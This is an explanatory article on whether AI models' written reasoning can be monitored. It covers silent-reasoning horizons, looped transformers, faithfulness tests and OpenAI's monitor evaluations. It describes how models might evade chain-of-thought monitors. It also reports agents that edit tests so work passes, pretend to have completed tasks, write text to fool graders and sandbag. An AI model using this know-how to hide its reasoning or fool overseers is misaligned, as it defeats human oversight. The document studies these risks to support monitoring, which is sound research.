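The method works only if the model writes down none of its reasoning. Customers can't turn thinking off on Astra, so the researchers set its reasoning effort to low, told it to answer at once and checked that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. In 31 of their 37 benchmarks, the answer is a single token, which leaves no room for reasoning. The other six require longer output, such as a computer program, and a model can do some of its reasoning while writing it. Including those six raised the estimate from 18.7 to 25.4 minutes, though they also differ in subject.

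### How far Astra moved

UK AISI measured Astra's time horizon on competition maths problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. UK AISI concluded that Astra's silent reasoning and its control over its chain of thought could let it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it does.

UK AISI also warned that contamination might have inflated the 30.9-minute figure. Competition problems are often posted online with their solutions, and a model trained on them may have memorized the answers. In that case, an immediate correct answer would be evidence of memory, and the time a person needs to solve the problem would be irrelevant.

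The forum post's broader suite gives a similar figure. The researchers think Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and they are fairly confident that it is between 8 minutes and an hour. On the suite's 897 competition maths problems alone, the median estimate is 24 minutes, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41, and UK AISI's figure is well within that interval. This agreement doesn't rule out contamination, because Astra might have memorised problems in both sets.

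The results on other subjects are more helpful. These are raw scores with no written reasoning, and GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles about patterns in grids | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
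| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its scores across the whole suite were 19.5 percentage points higher on average. According to the researchers, it improved most clearly on tasks that need serial reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. In the lookup task, where memorised competition answers wouldn't help, the model has to use each item to find the next, and Astra made no mistakes even with ten links in the chain.

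Some of the gap may come from the prompt, because the researchers gave Astra a different prompt than they gave other models. They report that it helped bring out silent reasoning, but they don't think it changed the overall findings.

The speed of the change surprised people who follow these measurements closely. *Think Fast*, the paper that introduced the suite, used data up to April 2026 and gave a median forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor and colleagues track the properties that make AI systems monitorable. They likewise report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

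### When the test runs out of hard problems

The figure of 15 to 40 minutes is partly a judgement about problems that nobody gave to Astra. The model scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few problems long enough for it to fail. With so few failures, the fitted curve is nearly flat. The fit to the real single-token data puts the 50% point at 2.5 hours, with an interval that extends far beyond the longest problems in the suite.

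To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's results didn't vary, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this method excludes everything Astra has mastered.

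A commenter objected that the original curve didn't predict those zeros, so the researchers must have had other evidence for them. One researcher replied that Astra already does badly on some short problems, such as KenKen and sudoku, so it would be odd for it to solve a 32-hour problem without writing anything down. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to add. The median estimate is 43 minutes with three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, but 13 minutes with twenty, starting at one hour.

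The published horizon for GPT-5.5 is also imprecise, at 3 minutes with an interval from 50 seconds to about an hour, which overlaps with Astra's interval. The raw scores are therefore better evidence of a change than the two horizons are. The exact number of minutes will stay uncertain until someone builds a suite with longer problems.

### Better prediction, less need to write

Astra may be a sudden case of something that happens gradually as models improve. A developer first trains a network to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model, and only later trains it to reason and follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

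perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4.

OpenAI found in November 2026 that better base models, as measured by perplexity, reason better without a chain of thought. It calls this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. But it takes the finding, together with its results on how well models control their chains of thought, to mean that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

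One plausible reason for the link is that the network has to make each prediction in a single forward pass. Ordinary text often gives a conclusion without the working, as in an answer key, the total on an invoice or a chess move in a game record. To predict those tokens well, the network has to work them out silently. If this is right, pretraining is partly practice in silent reasoning, and a developer trying only to build a better base model also improves its silent reasoning as a side effect.

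draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence in a LessWrong post in December. The post reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and the no-CoT ability of the finished models, and argues that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to gains in silent reasoning. Architecture can then add to those gains. draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

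A correlation across models can't easily show that perplexity itself is the cause. Newer base models are usually larger and trained on more and better data, and any of these differences could improve silent reasoning directly. The exact cause hardly matters to someone running a monitor, since developers change all of these together, but it would matter to anyone hoping to keep improving base models while limiting their silent reasoning.

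*Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026) gives more of the post's numbers, but it is a summary that an AI model wrote for a mostly unattended website, so these second-hand numbers deserve some caution. According to the summary, OpenAI's trend line appears to fit well partly because it includes Astra. When draganover fitted the line without Astra, the model was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. If that is right, perplexity explains the general rise but not Astra's jump, and the most obvious possible cause of the jump is a change in the network's design.

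### Running the same layers more than once

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Researchers also call this recurrent depth. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the effective depth of such a network as

effective depth = fixed layers + T × looped layers

where T is the number of times the looped layers run. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open-weight model from ByteDance, all 48 layers run four times, which makes 192. The model has no more weights than it would without the loop, but it can perform four times as many steps that build on one another before it has to write anything.

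Looping only part of the network adds less. The 60-layer transformer used earlier to illustrate Sheffield and colleagues' formula has an opaque serial depth of 4,920. If 20 of its layers ran four times, its effective depth would be 40 + 4 × 20, or 120 layers, and its opaque serial depth would double to 9,840. A task with 6,000 serial steps would then need about 50 written tokens rather than 100.

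Looping also removes the need to compress each result into a single token. A loop returns thousands of numbers at every position in the text, in a form that people can't read.

Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in it. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune news article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes looping as part of Astra's design and says it is commercially appealing because it can save computing power. Several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. They defended the amount of looping rather than denying its use, saying OpenAI had limited it so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

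Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless." He pointed out that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

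Kahn reports that several other critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. They feared that OpenAI would make looping normal and that competitors would copy it and loop more, until nobody could read how the strongest models reason. Their worry could be justified even if OpenAI is right about Astra, because a network can loop four times or forty without any visible change in the text it produces.

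### Is looping to blame?

According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Pachocki stressed that the computations in today's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4, a 2023 model, in depth. The article says he wanted to head off a race toward unmonitorable models that confused reporting could start.

If so, Astra is far from being able to reason for thousands of tokens' worth of steps without writing anything down. But the statement still allows a fourfold difference in depth between two current models, since one could have half the depth of GPT-4 and the other twice its depth. UK AISI's estimate rose more than eightfold from Sol to Astra, but this doesn't contradict the statement, because nobody knows how serial steps convert into human minutes. If a type of problem needs 70 steps, a model that can do 60 will fail nearly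 every problem of that type, while a model that can do 80 may solve most of them.

In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, Pachocki called monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The perplexity link could be one of those reasons. But architecture matters too, since OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes also improve silent reasoning.

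Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is responsible. As 华尔街见闻 summarises the argument, stronger models write shorter chains of thought because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. Raschka accepts that Astra is harder to monitor but sees no evidence that the loop is the cause.

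This explains well why a chain of thought shrinks from 5,000 tokens to 2,000. It explains less convincingly how a model follows a chain of ten lookups without writing any tokens, since a model that makes no mistakes still has to perform the ten steps. A monitor has less to read whichever explanation is correct.

### What small looped models show

In October 2026, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested the effect of looping directly. They used the two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, because these were the only open reasoning models whose number of loops researchers could change. They compared the default of four loops with six and eight. Nothing else about the network changes, so the experiment isolates the effect of looping better than any comparison between companies' models.

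Each of the eight tasks included a planted cue. In five of them, the cue was the correct answer, which the user offered as a guess. In the other three, it was a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor judged whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the cue and relied on it. The score adjusts for answers the model would have got right without the cue. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the cue and 30% without it, at least 50 of every 80 successes, or 62.5%, must be due to the cue. A monitor that flags 50% of the successes therefore scores 50/62.5, or 80%.

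More loops lowered the scores on three tasks when the researchers put the models under pressure to conceal the cue. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores stayed roughly level. Changes in ability don't seem to explain the declines. On most tasks, the models solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four, and changes in accuracy were almost uncorrelated with changes in monitorability. In some transcripts with more loops, the model used the user's guess to check an answer it had apparently reached on its own, or did not mention the guess.

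Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models had different training data and writing styles.

I don't expect these results to settle the argument about Astra. The Ouro models are tiny by comparison, and six or eight loops is more than their default. The cue was also a ready-made answer, which takes almost no reasoning to use, so there was little for extra depth to improve. A test with cues that the model has to work out, like the ones METR built, would be better evidence of whether looping lets a model skip written reasoning that it used to need.

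### Filler tokens, an older puzzle

In the 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked whether models actually use the reasoning they write. If a row of dots helped a model as much as written steps did, the benefit would not come from the content of those steps. Dots did not help the models of that time.

Astra does benefit from filler on competition maths. The researchers who estimated its time horizon added a plain count (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question and again allowed no written reasoning. Astra scored 77% without the count. A count to 10 raised its score by 2 percentage points, a count to 100 by 9.5, and a count to 500 by 12.4. Filler made little difference on most other benchmarks, and on one set of numerical questions about scheming, a count to 10 lowered the score by 14 points.

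Filler numbers can't add serial depth, because they are fixed in advance and so can't carry intermediate results back to the bottom layer. They do give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. The maths gain is also slight evidence against contamination, since a model that had simply memorised an answer shouldn't benefit from counting to 500 first.

### Half an hour of maths and half an hour of planning

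Readers of these results often ask what a schemer could do in that time. One commenter on the Astra estimate argued that even 4 minutes is plenty for a person to wonder whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough to plan a long project or get past good monitors, assuming AI companies are moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

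The 30-minute horizon describes how long a competition problem takes a person, but both comments treat it as the model's thinking time. A person spends much of that half hour on false starts, arithmetic and checking, and a network that recognises the right trick immediately skips most of that. Planning a theft for 30 minutes may also involve a very different amount of serial work from solving a competition problem for 30 minutes.

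A maths problem also gives the solver all the information it needs and has one correct answer. An agent planning sabotage has to find out which files matter, who checks them and what happens after its first change. It learns much of this only when its tools return results, so it can't work everything out in a single pass beforehand, however deep that pass is.

Astra's uneven scores are another reason for care. Its horizon ranges from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. KenKen and sudoku require satisfying many interacting constraints at once, and a plan that has to fool several people may be more like those puzzles than like algebra. But Astra scored 99%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5, on stories that test whether a reader can keep track of what each character knows, which is a useful skill for deception.

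Failure matters more in a covert plan than on a maths test, because an agent whose plan fails half the time will probably get caught. At 80% reliability, Astra's horizon in the fit above is only a minute and a half.

### Reasoning that leaves nothing to move

A developer can recover displaced reasoning, but not silent reasoning, by giving the monitor more to read. If the late-fee agent never writes down why it changed the test, even a full-context monitor can judge only the edit. To learn more, a developer would have to examine the network's internal activity or question the agent in some other way.

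Models that can solve longer tasks without a chain of thought should also move their reasoning into tool calls or final answers less often, because they need to write less of it down. A developer who saw less stray reasoning in its agents' scripts couldn't tell from that alone whether the agents had gone back to reasoning in the thinking block or had stopped writing their reasoning anywhere.

An agent can repeat its silent planning in each of the thousands of passes it makes during a long task, as a commenter worried, but it can't join those passes into one long silent chain of reasoning. A later pass can use what earlier passes computed, though only in a higher layer than the one that computed it, so a chain of dependent steps still ends at the network's top layer. To build a six-hour plan from half-hour pieces, the agent has to write down where each piece ended, and those notes may look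 innocent.

To test what happens beyond the limit, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol hard maths problems to solve covertly during ordinary software work. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Sol failed almost completely on some that it could normally solve. Astra solved those, but a full-context monitor caught it every time. Detection was easy because the monitor was looking for maths unrelated to the software. Reasoning about how to sabotage that software would be much harder to spot.

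## Whether the written reasoning does the work

Tests that forbid written reasoning measure what a model can do silently, but not whether written reasoning affects its answer when the model is free to write. A model may write two pages of reasoning even when it could have answered immediately. To find out whether this text affects the answer, researchers change the text and check whether the answer changes too, or they look inside the network for signs that the answer was already there before the model wrote the text.

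### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest method is truncation, in which researchers cut off a finished chain of thought after some number of sentences and make the model answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as "early answering".

Suppose a model writes six sentences about a maths problem and answers 42. Cutting the text at each point might give these results:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Model's confidence in it |
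|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 10% |
| 1 | 36 | 12% |
| 2 | 40 | 30% |
| 3 | 42 | 90% |
| 4 | 42 | 88% |
| 5 | 42 | 93% |
| 6 | 42 | 94% |

The model's answer settles at the third sentence of its reasoning, where its confidence jumps by 60 points, and the last three sentences don't change it. Over many runs, researchers make the model answer at each point in its reasoning and plot how often that answer matches the final one. If the answers usually match from the start, the model seldom needed the written reasoning.

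Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's written reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point on logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, even though the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other set except algebra.

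Those chains of thought averaged four sentences, far shorter than a modern reasoning model's. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ran the test on three recent open-weight models, keeping only runs in which the reasoning had helped. The answer usually settled in a single jump, as in the table. The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text after it often contained doubts and rechecks, but these had little or no effect on the forced answer. The text before it seems to have helped determine the answer, since models sometimes settled on one answer there and later dropped it for another.

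A forced answer is only the answer the model would give if someone stopped it at that point. The later text might still, for example, help it answer a follow-up question. The method also needs a single final answer, which an agent making hundreds of tool calls may not have. Scalena and colleagues didn't test agents.

Truncating the reasoning also removes extra positions the model can use for computing. Such positions helped Astra on competition maths even when they held only filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models on arithmetic and code-reading problems. Meaningless filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though many combinations of model, task and filler showed no gain. A model that does slightly worse after truncation may therefore have needed the extra positions more than the content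 of the text.

### Changing what the text says

Researchers can instead put a mistake in the reasoning. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four televisions. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the error, got 6%, and chose the wrong option. If such errors don't change the model's answer to a question, that answer probably doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

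Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems, either before or after the answer had settled. These are the shares of answers that stayed the same:

| Numbers altered | Edits before the answer settled | Edits after it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early text clearly matters more. But the comparison is a little unfair, because when the errors came later, the model still had the intact early working to use. Heavy late edits changed 28% of answers, so the later text also affects some answers.

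Editing can also make text look more important than it was. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models that hadn't been trained as reasoning models. On a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half. The models often followed misleading text even though they mostly didn't need any text to reach their answers. An edit that changes the answer therefore shows that text can determine the answer, but not that the original text did.

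### Looking for the answer inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They record the activations at some point in many runs, label each run with the answer the model eventually gave, and train the probe to predict that answer. They then test it on new questions.

To build their probes, Cox and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began its reasoning, then subtracted the average for runs that ended in "no" from the average for runs that ended in "yes". The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new run by how closely its activations point in that direction. On most tasks, the score separated future "yes" answers from future "no" answers with an accuracy measure above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the figures were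 0.69 to 0.88.

A successful probe shows that information about the answer is present, but the model may not be using it. Baherwani and colleagues make this point about their own probes, which could read correct answers from activations over filler text. On a different task, filler still helped when they blocked the filler positions from using any information from the question, so the benefit there couldn't have come from the model working on the problem in those positions.

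To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter it. Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote, and this flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. After the push, it called the sentence plausible and wrote in support that Messi is a basketball player. However, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier decision. In the one reasoning model they tried, pushing rarely changed the answer.

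A probe can fail even when the information is present in the model's activations. In one comparison on DeepSeek-R1, a probe that read one token at a time correctly predicted the final answer 32% of the time, close to guessing among four options. A probe that could combine activations from many tokens was right 88% of the time.

### Easy questions and hard ones

That comparison comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the subject. It tested two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU academic exam that mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

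At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

- a probe read the activations up to that point;
- the model itself gave a forced answer;
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor took much longer to reach similar accuracy. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided after it has settled on an answer. On the hard questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved more gradually.

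The performativity rate is the difference between how quickly the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy improve over a chain of thought. As a simplified example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% while the monitor's rises from 10% to 95%. The gains are 0.20 and 0.85, so the rate is 0.65. A rate near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it.

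| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers trained the probes only on the easier questions, and the probes were less accurate on the harder ones. This could have made the reasoning on hard questions look more genuine than it was. But forced answers, which don't depend on a probe, show the same pattern. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, so difficulty isn't the only thing that matters.

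Two of DeepSeek-R1's runs on the easier set illustrate these results. Asked about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had put more than 90% on the model's eventual answer from the start. In the other run, on a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

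Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the text changes course, such as "wait" followed by a correction. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those runs had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This suggests that such moments often reflect real uncertainty, although the abstract's "almost exclusively" is too strong, since the confident runs still had about half as many changes per step as the others. The researchers found that neither the text nor the probe consistently changed first.

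Difficulty also depends on the model. On the easier questions, probes could predict the largest DeepSeek model's answer early in its reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. If this pattern continues, more reasoning will become performative as models learn to answer more questions without needing the written reasoning.

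Other studies differ on how much difficulty matters. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family had more influence than difficulty on when an answer settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when nine open-weight models favoured the correct answer internally with when it appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, but much of that trend came from one planning benchmark. The method also counts only the appearance of the answer itself, so it can classify text as late even if a reader could already see which answer it was leading to.

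### Unneeded text and misleading text

It's easy to go from "the model didn't need this text" to "this text is false", but these are separate claims. Lanham and colleagues warned in 2023 that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning which drives the answer can be unfaithful. All four combinations are possible:

| | The text gives the real grounds | The text leaves out or misstates the grounds |
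|---|---|---|
| **The answer depends on the text** | A model multiplies two long numbers step by step and reports the product | A model works through a patient's lab results, and the patient's sex affects the diagnosis without appearing in the argument |
| **The answer doesn't depend on the text** | A model that knows 7 × 8 explains it correctly as seven eights | A model picks the option its user prefers and writes a scientific argument for it |

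Truncation and editing help determine which row a run belongs in, and planted cues help determine the column. In the "New World Order" run, the early answer shows only that the model probably didn't need the long review of the options. The review could still accurately explain why the chosen option is right. The claim that the model needed to recall the term is more misleading, because the probe could already decode its answer.

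Zaman and Srivastava apply the two kinds of test to the same runs. They take runs where the model followed a hint without mentioning it and replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, they count the reasoning as faithful, since the model was using it. This is reasonable evidence that the text served as reasoning, but a monitor looking for the hint still wouldn't find it there.

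### When necessary reasoning leaves out a cause

The top right of the table matters most for the argument that models must write out hard reasoning. METR repeated a subject-hiding experiment by Google DeepMind researchers, who had blamed earlier monitoring failures on tasks easy enough for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning and then rationalise afterwards.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested whether monitoring also fails when a task needs written reasoning. They gave four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families three hard prediction tasks: diagnosing thyroid conditions, diagnosing other illnesses from interviews, and guessing an Olympic athlete's sport. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it.

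The researchers then removed one fact at a time from the prompt and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version. As in the tests of looped models, the drop in correct answers without a fact gives the minimum share of answers that depended on it. They compared this share with how often the written reasoning used the fact. A language model judged whether each chain of thought used the fact or merely repeated it from the record.

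For Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed written reasoning. An entry recording whether there was a query about the patient's use of the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either one. On the interview task, the reasoning also left out much of the influence of age and sex.

The model may have needed to write out the lab results but been able to add the effect of the patient's sex at the end without writing about it. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without one fact, either the patient's sex or the thyroxine entry, and stopped it where the answer had settled. They then restored the fact but let the model use it only in the single pass that produced the answer. This gave about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Both facts therefore had most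 of their influence while the model was writing, even though the writing didn't mention that influence. The test covered only 13 and 14 patient records.

The result refutes the simple version of the claim that if a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning will reveal what shaped that answer. It also weakens the usual explanation for unmentioned hints, which is that the model chooses the hinted answer first and then rationalises it. In two of the smaller models, some hinted answers appeared only when the model wrote out its reasoning, so it couldn't have chosen them beforehand.

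Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when the suspicious part of the reasoning needs many consecutive steps devoted to it, unless training has taught the model to hide or garble those steps. They didn't test this, but METR's results with difficult clues fit the idea, because the models had to work out the clue itself in writing. A model needs no such calculation to use a patient's sex, which can affect many small judgements along the way.

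The omissions may also be innocent. Normal ranges for some lab results may differ between men and women, and a model could apply the right range without saying so, as a doctor might. Or the fact could bias the reasoning slightly at many points, or the model could reason about it without writing that reasoning down. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also used models with at most 31 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved misbehaviour.

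The late-fee agent's equivalent would be a preference for finishing quickly. The agent might need pages of reasoning to understand the rounding code, and the preference could make each repair look slightly harder than it is. By the end, changing the test would seem to follow from the analysis. A monitor could read all the necessary reasoning without finding a sentence about wanting to finish.

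## What monitors catch from reasoning, from actions and from both

A chain of thought can leave out part of what shaped a decision and still give a monitor enough information to judge that decision. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows this fact can follow every step. So researchers can measure how often a monitor reaches the right verdict from the part of the transcript it receives, without having to measure whether the reasoning is complete.

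OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) describes a broad set of tests that measure what monitors catch from a model's reasoning, its actions or both. OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), lists 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The result depends on both models, because even an honest chain of thought doesn't help a monitor that can't read it, such as one written in French for a monitor that can't read French.

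### Tests with a known answer

To grade a monitor, researchers need to know the truth about a run without relying on the model's reasoning. OpenAI's tests establish that truth in three ways.

*Intervention* tests work like the planted-cue experiments. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from medical records and sometimes also sees the patient's own guess, which is correct. The monitor has to judge whether the guess influenced the diagnosis. The researchers always tell the monitor that the model saw the guess, even when it didn't, so the monitor has to find evidence of that influence in the model's output.

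*Process* tests use maths and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the right answer. One problem asks for the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid routes, each using particular results from special relativity. A model that gets the right speed almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that route.

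*Outcome-property* tests concern behaviour that researchers can check from the results. For example, researchers give a model a coding task with a time limit that no program can meet. If the code passes all the test cases, the model must have cheated. In other tests, researchers tell the model to carry out sabotage alongside its normal work, then remove that instruction from the transcript before the monitor reads it.

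When a model attempted sabotage and failed, the grading sometimes labeled the run innocent, and so counted a monitor's correct detection as a false alarm. The researchers filtered out some of these runs as a short-term fix.

### How the score works

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean squared:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. If a monitor flags 80 of those and doesn't flag 855 of the 900 honest runs, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin for each run scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags every run or no runs scores zero.

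The researchers chose this measure because models misbehave at different rates. In the example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, and its accuracy would rise to 99% if the agent cheated in only 10 runs. Its g-mean² would be zero in both cases, so g-mean² allows fairer comparisons between models.

But a monitor with a high score can still be impractical. If the agent cheats in only 10 of 1,000 runs, the monitor that scored 0.76 still scores 0.76, but it catches 8 cheats and raises about 50 false alarms. A company that has to investigate every flag would mostly be investigating false alarms.

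Intervention tests use the same adjustment as the tests of looped models, based on the minimum share of answers that the added information must have caused. The score then becomes

g-mean² = adjusted true positive rate × √(TNR with the information × TNR without it)

where TNR is the true negative rate. In an example from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a model picks one of four options 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. At least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, must be due to the hint. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its adjusted rate is 60/71, or about 0.85. If it also leaves alone 90% of the runs it should in each condition, its score is 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.77.

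This adjustment overstates the monitor's performance. In the same example, the model actually follows the hint in 80 of the 85 cases and arrives at the answer by guessing in the other 5. A monitor that flags 51 of the 85 misses more than a third of the answers that the hint caused, but its adjusted rate is still 0.85.

With 30 samples per condition, chance alone will also make the information appear to have a positive effect on about half of the questions where it has none. Guan and colleagues later changed the method to use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. This corrected one of the paper's results, an apparent drop in monitorability on a sandbagging test late in a training run. Many of the supposed cases of sandbagging were ordinary wrong answers.

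### What the thinking adds

In these tests, monitors that saw only actions scored well below those that saw only the chain of thought and those that saw the full context. Monitors that saw only actions or a short chain of thought scored so low that OpenAI doubted whether anyone could rely on such monitoring for future systems.

Some results didn't fit the general pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative thinking of the models tested, but its actions were relatively informative. Monitors also did very badly on a test of flattery, in which models judged real anecdotes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In another test, models couldn't complete their tasks because an image or a working tool was missing. Some models pretended to have done the work, and monitors sometimes found no sign of this in the models' reasoning, probably because a lie this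 simple doesn't need written reasoning.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A small model that thinks for a long time can often match a larger model that thinks briefly, so developers can choose between them. OpenAI trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in pretraining compute and found that the smaller model thinking for longer was usually easier to monitor, but slightly less capable. It calls the lost ability and the extra computing a *monitorability tax*. However, it trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend.

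A monitor can occasionally do worse when it reads more of the transcript. While monitoring its own training runs, OpenAI found a few cases in which text in a model's final response fooled the monitor. The model had apparently written the text to impress the system grading it. This text wouldn't have affected a monitor that read only the chain of thought, so a developer might do better to run separate monitors on the thinking and the actions and compare their results.

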